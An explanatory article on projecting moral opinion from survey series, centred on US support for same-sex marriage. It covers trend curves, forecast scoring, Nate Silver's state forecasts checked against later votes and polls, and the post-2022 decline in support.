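# Extrapolating Survey Trends to Anticipate Future Moral Opinion

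## What it means to project an attitude series

Projecting moral opinion means estimating what a population will later think about a moral question from how its answers have changed so far. The estimate is based on an attitude series, which is a set of answers to the same survey question from comparable samples of people at repeated dates. Political scientists have extended such series to predict when each American state would come to favour same-sex marriage, and sociologists have used them to predict how a country's values would look once younger generations had replaced older ones. Fitting a line to past results and extending it is simple in principle, but it is hard to decide which results to include, which line to fit and how far to extend it.

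Researchers in artificial intelligence have taken up the same problem because language models learn from writing and ratings collected up to some date, and public opinion keeps changing after it. Developers first train a language model to predict text across an enormous body of writing, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls pre-training. In preference training, they then adjust the model to give the answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, prefer, for instance by rewarding the outputs people like and penalising the ones they do not.

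### Attitude series and projections

The main American source is the General Social Survey (GSS), run since 1972 by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. According to NORC's *About the GSS*, the survey repeats a standard core of questions to follow trends in opinions and behaviour. It was annual at first and now takes place every two years. The 2022 round began a move from face-to-face interviews to a mixture of interviews and web questionnaires, according to the *Description General Social Survey*. People sometimes answer differently on a screen than to an interviewer, so a sudden shift in a GSS series around that date may partly result from the change in method.

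Gallup, the polling company, runs a telephone poll on values every May. Since 2001, interviewers have read out a list of behaviours, 20 of them in 2026, and asked whether each is morally acceptable or morally wrong (*Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, Gallup 2026). Interviewers also ask whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, a question Gallup first asked in 1996. The May 2026 poll reached 1,001 adults and had a margin of sampling error of plus or minus four percentage points (Gallup 2026).

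A projection is the value a series would reach if a stated pattern continued. It becomes a forecast when someone asserts that the series will reach that value. Demographers have reason to distinguish the two words, though many writers use them as synonyms. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that a population projection remains valid even if its conditions are never met, unless someone miscalculated it. They also observe that many users would like to read projections as unconditional forecasts. People read projections of opinion the same way. The statement "Support will reach 78% in 2026 if it keeps rising at the present rate" is arithmetic, so no later poll can refute it. Without the "if" clause, it becomes a claim about the world that a poll could refute.

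### The steps of a projection

Projecting an attitude series starts with choosing a question, and small differences matter. Up to 2005 Gallup mostly asked about marriages "between homosexuals", and afterwards about marriages "between same-sex couples". In May 2006 it tested each wording on half the sample and found 42% support with the newer wording and 39% with the older, a gap small enough to be chance. The order of the questions seems to have mattered more. In May 2004, when interviewers had already asked about gay rights and relations, 42% of respondents favoured recognising same-sex marriages. In March and July 2004, without those earlier questions, 33% and 32% did. Gallup prints the two kinds of reading in separate tables. Combining them into one series would show a nine-point rise between March and May 2004.

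A projection also depends on which years it is based on. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld 2017) tracks a GSS question on sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. Americans grew more disapproving from 1973 to 1991, when 77% answered "always wrong". Two years later the figure was 66%, and it kept falling. A line fitted to the first eighteen years would have predicted rising disapproval over the next twenty-five, when disapproval fell. Even when the direction holds, the starting year can change the slope a good deal. In 2009, Gallup found 40% support for same-sex marriage. Support had risen by one point a year since 1996 (27%) and by half a point a year since 1999 (35%), but it had fallen since 2007 (46%).

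The third choice is which curve to use. A linear trend adds the same number of percentage points each year. A logit trend adds the same amount each year to the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the share in favour divided by the share not in favour. The share therefore changes more slowly as it nears 0% or 100%. Two Gallup readings, 27% in 1996 and 71% in 2022, are enough to show the difference.

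Support rose by 44 points in the 26 years to 2022, or 44 ÷ 26 = 1.69 points a year. If this linear trend continued from 71% in 2022, support would reach 71 + 4 × 1.69 = 77.8% in 2026. By 2050 it would reach 71 + 28 × 1.69 = 118%, which is impossible.

For the logit trend, both readings have to become log-odds:

- 1996: ln(0.27 ÷ 0.73) = −0.995
- 2022: ln(0.71 ÷ 0.29) = 0.895
- yearly step: (0.895 + 0.995) ÷ 26 = 0.0727

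Four more steps bring the log-odds to 1.186, which the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), where x is the log-odds, converts to a share of 76.6%. Twenty-eight steps from the same starting point bring them to 2.931, or 95%. The yearly gain shrinks as support rises past half, from about 1.8 points at 50% to 1.5 at 71% and a third of a point at 95%.

| Year | Linear trend | Logit trend | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
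| 2022 | 71.0% | 71.0% | 0 |
| 2026 | 77.8% | 76.6% | 1.2 |
| 2030 | 84.5% | 81.4% | 3.1 |
| 2040 | 101.5% | 90.1% | 11.4 |
| 2050 | 118.4% | 94.9% | 23.4 |

For the first few years the choice of curve hardly matters, because the curves differ by only one percentage point, which no ordinary poll could detect. By 2040 the choice matters more than sampling error. The readings up to 2022 cannot show which curve is right, because both curves pass exactly through the two data points.

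Staying below 100% is little reason to trust the logit trend, which still assumes that almost everyone will eventually agree. If a fifth of the public never will, the ceiling is 80%, and the same kind of curve through the same two readings gives 73.9% in 2026 and 79.5% in 2050. Using all of Gallup's readings in between would narrow the choice of curves somewhat, but how closely a curve fits past data is a poor guide to how well it will forecast. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012), a checklist of 32 principles, warns against choosing a time-series model by its fit to the data used to estimate it.

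Stating a projection's uncertainty is harder than extending the curve, and projectors often leave it out. The encyclopedia article *Projections and Forecasts, Population* distinguishes between demographers' practices of publishing a single path, a few scenarios, or a probability distribution. A single path hides the uncertainty. Scenarios show a spread, but not how likely the high or low one is. A prediction interval addresses this by giving a range that should contain the later value a stated share of the time. The probabilities need some basis, and demographers have used expert judgment, the statistical behaviour of the series, and the errors of earlier projections.

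Sampling error alone sets a minimum width for the prediction interval in the Gallup example. Suppose the 1996, 2022 and 2026 polls all have the four-point margin. The linear projection for 2026 equals 1.154 times the 2022 reading minus 0.154 times the 1996 reading, so its margin is 4 × √(1.154² + 0.154²), or 4.7 points. Including the 2026 poll's own sampling error raises the margin to √(4.7² + 4²), or 6.1 points. The 95% interval for the 2026 poll result runs from about 72% to 84%.

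That is surely too narrow, because the calculation assumes the line is right. The line passes through 49% in 2009, when Gallup measured 40%. Since opinion was nine points off the line in the middle of the period, it could be at least that far off after the period ends.

### Two ways for average opinion to change

Each round of these polls draws a new sample, so the average can move without any individual changing their mind. This happens through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views enter the adult population. A cohort is the people born in the same years. The average can also move through within-cohort change, when members of a cohort change their minds. Most series contain some of both, and researchers have formulas for dividing the total change between them.

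The distinction matters to forecasters because generational replacement can be predicted further ahead than changes of mind. Everyone who will be over sixty in 2050 is already an adult and can be surveyed now. Replacement is slow for the same reason. Changes of mind can come quickly, stop or reverse. In the GSS data that Rosenfeld examined, the older generations were becoming more hostile to gay sex until about 1990. Around 1992, people then aged about 60, 40 and 20 all started becoming less hostile at the same time, which generational turnover could not produce. Rosenfeld cites the sociologist Dawn Baunach's estimate that replacement accounts for less than half of the recorded liberalisation. A forecast based on replacement alone would have predicted the right direction but far too little change.

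### Scoring a forecast

Once the later survey result is available, the simplest way to score a forecast is by its absolute error, the distance in points between the forecast and the result. The average absolute error over many forecasts measures a method's accuracy. The textbook chapter *Error measures* distinguishes this from bias, which is the average of the signed errors and shows whether a method runs systematically high or low. A forecaster who is ten points too high half the time and ten points too low the other half has no bias but an average absolute error of ten points.

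Prediction intervals should be tested for coverage, separately from the accuracy of the central forecasts. Of a hundred 95% intervals, about 95 should contain the later survey result. If only 60 do, the forecaster was overconfident, even if the central forecasts were accurate. Width also matters, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the result but is uninformative.

An average error of five points is hard to interpret without a comparison. A baseline forecast is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "same slope as before", that a better method has to beat. These rules can be hard to beat. The forecasting chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a finding by Morlidge that, across multiple businesses, half of the forecasts did no better than "no change". In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler proposed building the comparison into the score by dividing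 a forecast's error by the average one-step-ahead error of the no-change rule on the data used for fitting. A score of 2 means the forecast's error was about twice that average.

The Gallup series shows why a single forecast is weak evidence for or against a method. In 2009, assuming no change would have given 40% for 2022 and missed by 31 points, while continuing the slope since 1996 would have given 53% and missed by 18. From 2022, assuming no change did better. It missed Gallup's May 2026 figure of 65% by 6 points, compared with 11.6 for the logit trend and 12.8 for the linear trend. Judging a method fairly requires many forecasts, on different questions and from different starting dates. Ten questions about sex and marriage in one country are not ten independent tests, because opinion on them tends to move together.

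Projections also tend to be less accurate the further ahead they look. Demographers have been checking their projections against outcomes for longer than students of opinion have, and *Projections and Forecasts, Population* reports that United Nations projections for individual countries had an average error of 4.8% at five years and 17% at thirty. Population is probably easier to project than opinion, since most of the people in a ten-year projection are already alive when the demographer makes it.

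### How fast opinion usually moves

Same-sex marriage is the favourite example in this field, and it is an unusual one. Rosenfeld measured how unusual by collecting every attitude question that the GSS had repeated at least three times over at least ten years, 483 in all, and fitting a straight line to each. He did the same for 187 questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The figures are points of change per year, ignoring direction:

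| | GSS (483 questions) | Election studies (187 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 95th percentile | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| 99th percentile | 1.53 | 1.76 |

Approval of same-sex marriage in the GSS rose by 1.76 points a year, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, the largest total change of any question in that survey. The election studies show somewhat faster movement, partly because their question wording varied more, and a change in wording can look like a change in opinion. Rosenfeld also warns that the exact ranking of issues by speed of change depends on the years and the measure. Over the whole GSS period, support for legalising marijuana appears to have grown more slowly than support for same-sex marriage, but from 1988 onwards the two grew at nearly the same rate in log-odds (0.068 and 0.066 a year).

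The median is the more useful number for an unfamiliar question. At 0.24 points a year, a series moves less than five points in twenty years, roughly the sampling error of a single Gallup poll. Abortion is closer to this pattern: 48.9% of Americans in 1972 thought that a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to a legal abortion, and 43.9% thought so in 2016. On a question like that, it is very hard to make a more accurate forecast than "no change". Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues reach a compatible view using a different approach in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*. They sort opinion into three patterns and find long-term trends only on issues of cultural shift, where a society's values are changing. On other issues, opinion moves up and down around a fairly stable average.

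People usually project attitude series that have moved, and one that stands out for its speed may have moved fast partly because of a temporary burst. Rosenfeld's rates do not measure how often this happens, since they capture sustained movement in one direction and understate change that later reversed. In his example, from Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country, the share of Americans naming civil rights or race rose from about 5% to 50% within 1963 and was back below 20% by 1965.

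## State-by-state forecasts of support for same-sex marriage

Forecasters of opinion on same-sex marriage could draw on a record of actual votes, which most moral questions lack. By the spring of 2009, 29 American states had held 30 votes on whether to ban same-sex marriage in their constitutions (Arizona voted twice), and the ban passed in all but one. Nate Silver, a statistician who forecast elections on the website FiveThirtyEight, used those results to estimate when voters in each state would turn against such a ban. He built three models, in 2009, 2011 and 2013, and his forecasts were specific enough that later votes and polls could show them to be wrong.

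### The 2009 model

Silver wrote up the first model in April 2009, on the day Iowa's Supreme Court ruled that the state constitution protects same-sex marriage. Opponents could overturn the ruling only by amending the constitution, which required approval by two successive sessions of the legislature and then a popular vote. Silver did not expect that vote before 2012, so it mattered whether Iowans would still support a ban by then.

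The method was a regression, a formula that estimates one quantity from several others. *You Have Already Lost* (2009), a post by a blogger in Utah, reproduces Silver's text, which gives three predictors of the share of the vote that a ban would win:

- the year of the vote
- the share of the state's adults who told Gallup in 2008 that religion was an important part of their daily lives
- the share of white evangelicals in the state

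These variables accounted for about three-quarters of the variation among the 30 votes. Race, education and party registration added nothing useful once religiosity was in the formula. Whether a ban also covered civil unions made no significant difference.

The two religious measures set each state's starting level of support for a ban, and predicted support then fell by slightly less than two points a year. Silver estimated that a ban in Iowa would have won 56.0% of the vote in 2009 and would win 50.4% in 2012, so 2013 was the first year in which Iowans would reject one. He applied the same yearly decline to every state and forecast that 11 states would already reject a ban in 2009, 24 by 2012 and 39 by 2016. Texas would follow in 2018 and Mississippi, the last, in 2024.

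Silver estimated the formula from 30 votes, including California's 2008 vote on Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage. He cited California as a sign of the formula's accuracy because it gave 52.1% for the ban, almost exactly the actual result. But the match doesn't show how well the formula forecasts votes outside those 30.

Silver's date of 2013 for Utah was an early reason for doubt. The blogger who copied out the list thought Silver had forgotten about the Mormon church. The formula had a separate term for white evangelicals but not for Latter-day Saints, who could affect the estimate only through the general question about religion. Box Turtle Bulletin (2009), a blog on gay politics, pointed out that the dates applied to passing a new ban, not repealing an existing one, and that thirty states already had bans.

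Silver also named two ways the dates could be wrong. There could be a backlash, like the one against drug legalisation in the 1980s, or support for same-sex marriage could rise so sharply that the dates would be too late.

### The vote in Maine

The first test came seven months later, in November 2009, when Maine voters decided whether to repeal a state law allowing same-sex marriage. Silver gave the repeal a 70% chance of failing, but it passed with 53% of the vote (The Advocate, 2009).

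Silver replied that being on the wrong side of a 70:30 bet needs little defence. That is fair, since a single vote cannot show whether the odds were right. But the miss also counts against the 2009 dates, because Maine was one of the 11 states he had listed as already opposed to a ban.

Silver considered several explanations. One was a "Bradley effect", in which some people hide from pollsters a view that they will express in the voting booth. It is named after a Black mayor of Los Angeles who polled well but lost the 1982 election for governor of California. However, one polling firm had forecast the Maine result exactly, which counted against this explanation. A month later Silver suggested another, reported by the gay news site Queerty (2009), that every earlier vote had been about a state constitution, while Maine's only vetoed an ordinary law. National polls gave this some support. At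 a time when more Americans opposed same-sex marriage than supported it, 54% opposed an amendment to ban it and 40% favoured one, according to figures from Silver quoted in The New Civil Rights Movement's *FiveThirtyEight*. Some people evidently disliked both same-sex marriage and amending a constitution over it. Silver also wondered, in remarks that Queerty printed, whether the model had erred because Maine was secular but rural, and whether opponents had been keener to turn out in an off-year election.

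All of these are plausible, which makes it hard to choose among them. Silver had about thirty past votes to learn from and one surprise to explain, so he could have added any of them to the formula and made Maine fit.

### Linear and accelerated versions in 2011

Silver rebuilt the model in 2011, using the 34 votes then available. The new model's predictors were a state's median age, its balance of liberals and conservatives, and its religiosity, according to the blog post *Beyond NY*. Silver also separated bans on marriage alone from bans that covered civil unions too, because the broader bans had tended to pass by smaller margins.

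The larger change was in how the model treated time. A linear version assumed slow, steady growth in support. An accelerated version assumed faster growth, matched to the sharp recent rise in national polls. Melloy reported in *Analyst* that the model used polls nowhere else. The linear version predicted that a ban on same-sex marriage alone would have passed in 36 states if every state had voted in 2012. The accelerated version predicted that a ban also covering civil unions would have passed in 15.

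*Beyond NY* also reported a margin of error of about eight points either way, which equals four years of change at two points a year. If the 2009 model was no more precise, and there is little reason to think it was, then Iowa's date of 2013 meant some time between 2009 and 2017, a range that a list with one year beside each state does not show.

Five states voted on same-sex marriage in 2012, starting with North Carolina in May. Thorp and Bullock (2012), in *Nate Silver's Doomy Amendment One Forecast*, reported that the linear version of Silver's model predicted the state's ban would pass by 19 points, and the accelerated version by 7. In November, Minnesota voters rejected a constitutional ban, Maryland and Washington voters upheld laws allowing same-sex marriage, and Maine voters approved it after rejecting it in 2009. The law professor Robin Fretwell Wilson counted 29 consecutive wins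 for constitutional bans before November 2012, excluding Arizona's rejection of one in 2006 (Wilson, in *Marriage of necessity*).

The following March, Silver compared the forecasts with the results in a post that Box Turtle Bulletin (2013) quoted. Support for same-sex marriage averaged 50.1% across the five states. The linear version had forecast 48.8% (1.3 points too low), and the accelerated version had forecast 53.6% (3.5 points too high).

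The forecasts were less accurate for individual states than the averages suggest. Both versions underestimated support in Maryland and Minnesota and overestimated it in Maine, North Carolina and Washington. The linear version's five errors averaged −1.3 points, for a total of −6.5. Because three of them were positive, the underestimates in Maryland and Minnesota must have totaled more than 6.5 points, or over three points each on average. The accelerated version's errors totaled 17.5 points, so its three overestimates must have averaged more than 5.8 points. The linear version's average error was small partly because its overestimates and underestimates offset each other.

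The same votes, with Maine's in 2009, also give a rough check on the dates in the 2009 list.

| Vote | Date in the 2009 list | Expected winner | Actual winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2009 | 2009 | Supporters | Opponents |
| North Carolina, 2012 | 2019 | Opponents | Opponents |
| Maryland, 2012 | 2012 | Supporters | Supporters |
| Washington, 2012 | 2009 | Supporters | Supporters |
| Maine, 2012 | 2009 | Supporters | Supporters |
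| Minnesota, 2012 | 2013 | Opponents | Supporters |

Silver's dates correctly predicted four of the six votes and missed Minnesota by one year. Predicting that opponents of same-sex marriage would always win would have been right for all but one of the 34 votes in the 2011 data, but for only two of these six. Silver's dates therefore did better than that baseline, though on very few cases. The comparison is also a little unfair to Silver, because his dates were for votes on constitutional bans and only the North Carolina and Minnesota votes were of that kind.

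*Gay marriage How are we doing*, a 2013 reader's post on the liberal site Daily Kos, compared Silver's dates with each state's marriage law and found the dates fairly accurate on average, with a lot of variation. But laws are a poor measure of opinion, because courts had moved ahead of voters in some states and governors had blocked legislatures in others.

### The 2013 model and the plateau warning

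In March 2013, as the Supreme Court heard two cases on same-sex marriage, Silver took a new approach based on data about individual voters. He used 2008 exit polls from three states to estimate how more than a dozen voter characteristics correlated with support or opposition, then estimated how each state would have voted in 2008 based on the makeup of its population. According to Wilson, the estimates showed majority support in only nine states, all in the Northeast.

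Silver then projected the estimates forward, assuming that national support would keep rising by one and a half points a year (quoted in Miller 2013, *Projecting the future*). Support would rise somewhat faster in states with more swing voters and more slowly in states with fewer. He put support in Georgia at 38.2% in 2012, according to Atlanta Daily World's *Nate Silver Predicts Georgia Will Be One of Only 6 States Opposed*. Eight years at the national rate would bring Georgia to 50.2%, but Silver projected just short of a majority there in 2020, so he must have projected slightly slower growth there than in the country as a whole.

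The 2013 model predicted majority support in 32 states by 2016 and 44 by 2020. Wilson's figures for 2016 leave 19 states below half, which implies that the 32 includes the District of Columbia. The six expected holdouts in 2020 were South Carolina, Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Alabama and Mississippi, the first four within two points of a majority. The 2009 list also has 44 states rejecting a ban by 2020, but its six holdouts include Oklahoma and Tennessee instead of Georgia and Louisiana.

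Silver wrote that the new model predicted the 2012 results "quite accurately", but he built it after those votes, so this is hindsight, like the California figure in 2009.

Silver was confident because the trend had been so steady. Even if current voters stopped changing their minds, Silver argued, cohort replacement would probably be enough for same-sex marriage to narrowly win a national referendum by 2016. Reversing the trend "might require a religious revival among the youngest generation of Americans". The Daily Beast's *Nate Silver Predicts Gay Marriage Will Have Majority Support in 44 States* (2013) includes both that remark and a warning from Nate Cohn, then a writer at The New Republic. Cohn accepted that support had been rising by about two points a year but doubted that it would keep rising everywhere. Cohn argued that evangelicals were slower to change their minds. As other groups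 ran out of people to persuade, the national rise would slow unless evangelicals changed faster, and support could plateau. Parts of the South, the Plains and the West would then keep their bans, and the Supreme Court might have to settle the matter.

For several years Silver looked too cautious and Cohn mistaken. Silver (2015), in *Change Doesn't Usually Come This Fast*, put the actual rise since 2004 at about 2.5 points a year and called the earlier forecasts too conservative. Later figures fit Cohn's view better. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) has asked about same-sex marriage in large national surveys for over a decade. Its *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) reports that national support rose from 53% in 2015 to 69% in 2022, then slipped to 65% in 2025. The average rise over the decade was 1.2 points a year, a little below the rate Silver had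 assumed in 2013. Support among white evangelical Protestants was still only 37% in 2025. Among religiously unaffiliated Americans, where it had little room left to rise, support went from 78% in 2015 to 87% in 2021 and back to 82% in 2025. This is roughly the pattern Cohn described, though support levelled off at around two-thirds, years after the Supreme Court had acted. Cohn gave neither a level nor a date, so we cannot score the warning as we can Silver's numbers.

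### A national projection for 2016

In 2014, the political scientist Andrew Flores made a simpler projection for the whole country. Flores pooled national surveys on same-sex marriage and fitted a linear and an accelerated trend. According to Daily Kos, the linear trend put support at just over 56% by 2016, and the accelerated trend put it about five points higher. Flores favoured the accelerated trend.

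The General Social Survey found 59.2% support in 2016. The linear projection was about three points too low and the accelerated one about two points too high, which slightly favours acceleration. But Silver reports that the same survey found 57% in 2014, so assuming no change after that would also have missed by only about two points. Differences between surveys could explain both projections' errors, and the five state votes of 2012 had favoured the linear projection, so neither test settles which projection is better.

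Extrapolating from the recent years of fastest growth would have greatly overestimated later support. The Williams Institute's *Trends in Public Support for Marriage for Same-Sex Couples by State* (2015) found that support had grown by an average of 2.6 points a year since 2004, but by 6.2 points a year since 2012. At the faster rate, support would have risen from PRRI's 53% in 2015 to 103% in 2023. It actually rose by 2.3 points a year from 2015 to 2022, close to the longer-run average.

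### Polls in place of votes

In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that every state must license same-sex marriages. The ruling made state bans unenforceable and left little reason to vote on new ones. Most of the votes that could have tested Silver's forecast dates therefore never took place, so the dates have to be checked against polls instead.

Polls can differ from ballot results because a poll of adults includes many people who do not vote, and a pollster's question is rarely the text on the ballot. In North Carolina, the amendment was ahead by 14 and 16 points in surveys that used its text. It did much worse in surveys where respondents were told that it would also ban civil unions, according to Thorp and Bullock. Since both of Silver's versions overestimated support for same-sex marriage there, the ban must have won by more than 19 points, a wider margin than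 in either poll that used the ballot text. In 2013 Silver still expected same-sex marriage to do worse at the ballot than in polls, the Davis Vanguard reported, and the forecasts from that year allow for this.

That gap matters when reading PRRI's state figures. *Public opinion of same-sex marriage in the United States* reports that in 2020 PRRI found majority support in 46 states and plurality support (more support than opposition, but not over half) in the other four.

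| Year and model | States forecast to side with same-sex marriage | States with majority support in PRRI's polls |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, from the 2009 model | 44 | 46 |
| 2020, from the 2013 model | 44 | 46 |
| 2025, from the 2009 model | 50 | 48 |

These scores are good, and much better than a forecast of no change would have earned. Silver estimated that in 2012 only 20 states and the District of Columbia had majorities in support, so assuming no change would have missed the 2020 count by 26 states. But the test was easy. With national support at 67% in 2020, nearly every state was bound to have a majority, and a forecast of majorities in all fifty would have missed by only four.

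The number of states with majority support also depends on the gap between polls and ballots. If support at the ballot box were five points below PRRI's figure, the number for 2025 would fall from 48 to 41, because nine states had 55% support or less that year. Whether Silver's forecast of 44 states for 2020 was too low or too high therefore depends on the size of a gap that nobody has measured well.

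The states expected to come last allow a closer comparison:

| State | First year against a ban (2009 model) | Majority by 2020 (2013 model) | PRRI support, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 2019 | No | 54% |
| Louisiana | 2019 | No | 53% |
| Oklahoma | 2021 | Yes | 53% |
| South Carolina | 2021 | No | 56% |
| Arkansas | 2022 | No | 50% |
| Tennessee | 2022 | Yes | 55% |
| Alabama | 2023 | No | 54% |
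| Mississippi | 2024 | No | 47% |

Arkansas and Mississippi, the only states without a majority in 2025, were on both lists of stragglers. The forecast that Mississippi would reach a majority in 2024 is hard to fault. A PRRI release of March 2025 found majorities in every state, according to *A majority of people in every single state support marriage equality*, a Why Marriage Matters campaign page, and the next survey put Mississippi at 47%. That difference may be only sampling error. PRRI interviewed just over 22,000 people in 2025, about 440 for the average state, which gives a margin of error of nearly five points even for a simple random sample. The margin is wider for small states such as Alaska, where PRRI put support at 93% in 2020, according to Equaldex's *Support for same-sex marriage (US)*, and at 71% in 2025.

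Averaging over groups of states removes much of this noise. The 11 states that Silver dated to 2009 averaged 75% support in PRRI's 2025 survey. The 13 dated 2010 to 2012 averaged 66%, the 15 dated 2013 to 2016 averaged 63%, and the 11 dated 2018 or later averaged 55%. The order still roughly holds after sixteen years, though some states are well out of place. West Virginia, dated 2015, had the third-lowest support at 52%, while Minnesota, dated 2013, was at 74%. Utah was at 60%, below the average for its group, and Latter-day Saints nationally were at 47%.

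Silver's 2009 model got the order of the states right because its religious measures identified which states were most opposed at the time, and the states have mostly kept their places. The part of the model that forecasts change is the yearly drift. Over sixteen years, it was right about the direction and roughly right about the pace, though it was too slow for the first half of that period and too fast after 2022.

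### State votes since 2015

Since the ruling, five states have voted on whether to remove an old restriction on same-sex marriage from their constitutions, and all five approved the removal. Nevada voted in 2020, California, Colorado and Hawaii in November 2024, and Virginia on 3 November 2026 (McFall, 2026, *State constitutions with same-sex marriage restrictions after Virginia vote*).

| State | First year against a ban (2009 model) | Year of repeal vote | Years between |
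|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 2009 | 2020 | 11 |
| California | 2010 | 2024 | 14 |
| Colorado | 2010 | 2024 | 14 |
| Hawaii | 2010 | 2024 | 14 |
| Virginia | 2015 | 2026 | 11 |

All five results agree with Silver's dates, but they are a weak test of his forecasts. Even if the dates were off by four years in either direction, every one of these states should have reached majority support for same-sex marriage long before it voted. The stakes were also lower, because same-sex couples could already marry in all of these states.

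Virginia is the most informative of the five. Its voters had approved the ban in 2006, and they removed it after national support had begun to fall. PRRI measured support in the state at 71% in 2021 and 68% in 2025, so the repeal would have failed only if the vote had fallen far below the polls. The result rules out a gap that large in Virginia, but not a gap of five or ten points, since the repeal would still have passed.

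Supporters can also choose, to some extent, where to seek a repeal, and they have little reason to start in states where they might lose. Silver forecast dates of 2016 or later for twelve states, from Missouri to Mississippi. Of these, only North Carolina has voted on same-sex marriage since 2009, and all twelve still have their restrictions.

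## The fall in support for same-sex marriage after 2022

Silver and Flores both assumed that support for same-sex marriage would keep rising. In Gallup's polls, it rose to 71% in 2022, stayed there in 2023, and then fell to 65% by May 2026 (*U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak*, 2026). The simple linear and logit trends had given 77% to 78%, about 12 points too high. Roughly half of that error arose because support did not rise above 71% as the trends predicted, and the rest because it fell.

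Answers to related questions fell as well:

| Year | Same-sex marriage should be valid (Gallup) | Gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable (Gallup) | Changing one's gender morally acceptable (Gallup) | Favour same-sex marriage (PRRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 70% | 69% | 46% | – |
| 2022 | 71% | 71% | – | 69% |
| 2023 | 71% | 64% | 43% | 67% |
| 2024 | 69% | 64% | 44% | 67% |
| 2025 | 68% | 64% | 40% | 65% |
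| 2026 | 65% | 62% | 38% | – |

Support for same-sex marriage and moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations fell mostly at different times, which is hard to explain with a single cause. Moral acceptance dropped seven points between May 2022 and May 2023, while support for same-sex marriage did not change. Over the next three years, support for same-sex marriage fell six points and moral acceptance only two. The largest fall in PRRI's surveys was in support for laws against discrimination in jobs and housing, a less contested subject, which went from 80% in 2022 to 72% in 2025.

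### Whether the fall exceeds sampling error

Each Gallup poll has a margin of error of four points, so the difference between two polls has a margin of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. A fall of six points only just exceeds that. Gallup rounds its results to whole numbers, so the unrounded fall could be as small as five points, which is within the margin. Measuring from the highest poll also tends to exaggerate a fall, because the highest of several polls is probably high partly by chance.

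Using all five polls from 2022 to 2026 is fairer. A straight line fitted to them falls by 1.5 points a year, with a margin of error of 4 ÷ √10, or about 1.3 points. A flat trend is therefore unlikely, but a decline of only a quarter of a point a year would still fit the polls.

PRRI's surveys are much better suited to testing whether support fell. The 2025 sample of 22,111 people had a margin of error of 0.87 points, so the difference between two samples of that size has a margin of about 1.2 points. The fall from 69% to 65% is more than three times that margin and too large to be explained by rounding, so support did fall, though not by much.

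Strong support for same-sex marriage probably fell by less than the nine points PRRI reports between 2022 and 2025. According to PRRI's *2025 American Values Atlas LGBTQ Module Wave 1-4* (2026), the share strongly in favour fell from 44% to 35%, while the share in favour but not strongly rose from 25% to 30%. But in August and December 2022, unusually many people gave strong answers on both sides, not only on same-sex marriage but also on discrimination law and businesses refusing to serve gay customers. A change in how PRRI ran those two waves would explain this more easily than a sudden rise in conviction on all three issues. In March and June 2022, 40% and 39% were strongly in favour, so the fall measured from those waves is four or five points.

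### A poll with a "not sure" option

Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* reports that an Economist/YouGov survey of 1,559 adults in late July 2026 found only 54% support, apparently a much steeper fall. In the survey, 32% said same-sex marriage should not be legal and 13% were not sure.

Opposition was 32% in both YouGov's June poll and Gallup's May poll, but 13% of YouGov's respondents took no side, compared with 3% of Gallup's. Among people who gave an opinion, support was 54 ÷ 86, or 63%, in the YouGov poll and 65 ÷ 97, or 67%, in Gallup's. This reduces the gap in support from 11 points to four, which sampling error could produce. The answer options may not be the only difference between the polls, because YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of adult citizens (YouGov, 2026).

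Support had not fallen in YouGov's series either. It was 54% in both October 2025 and June 2026. Star Observer's *New Poll Shows U.S. Support For Same-Sex Marriage Has Dropped* compared the October figure with Gallup's 70% from 2021 and reported a marked drop. Most of that drop came from switching pollsters. A forecaster who scored the simple trends against YouGov's 54% would make the same mistake and nearly double the trends' measured error.

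### Party cues

An obvious possible explanation for the fall is what political scientists call party cues. Many people have no settled view on a political question and take one from their party's leaders. Gallup found that Republican support fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 46% in 2024 (Baptist News Global), 41% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, while Democratic support was 87% in both 2022 and 2026.

Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* puts support among independents at 76% in 2025, slightly higher than in 2022, so until then the fall had come entirely from Republicans. A year later, support had fallen nine points among independents, to 67%, and four points among Republicans. If about 400 of Gallup's respondents were independents, the margin of error for a one-year change is also about nine points, so it will take another poll to show whether the drop among independents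 was real.

Gallup's Jeffrey Jones told Axios that the 2024 election campaign could have been part of the cause (Lotz, 2026, *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*), but Republican support had already begun to fall by May 2023. Disputes over transgender people fit the dates better. *A Decade Since The Remarkable Rise of Transgender Rights* (University of Michigan Press, 2025) describes growing support from 2021 for banning transgender athletes from women's and girls' sports, and a marked shift in 2022 after heavy media coverage. The share of Republicans who find changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026. Hostility over transgender issues may have spread to gay people and their marriages, but the polls show only that the two declines overlapped.

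A bigger difficulty is that PRRI found no comparable Republican fall. Its autumn 2020 survey of about 2,500 people, which CNN (2020) reported, gives an earlier reading to set beside the one for 2025:

| Support for same-sex marriage | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2022 | 55% | 73% | 87% |
| Gallup, 2025 | 41% | 76% | 88% |
| Gallup, 2026 | 37% | 67% | 87% |
| PRRI, 2020 | 50% | 76% | 80% |
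| PRRI, 2025 | 49% | 69% | 83% |

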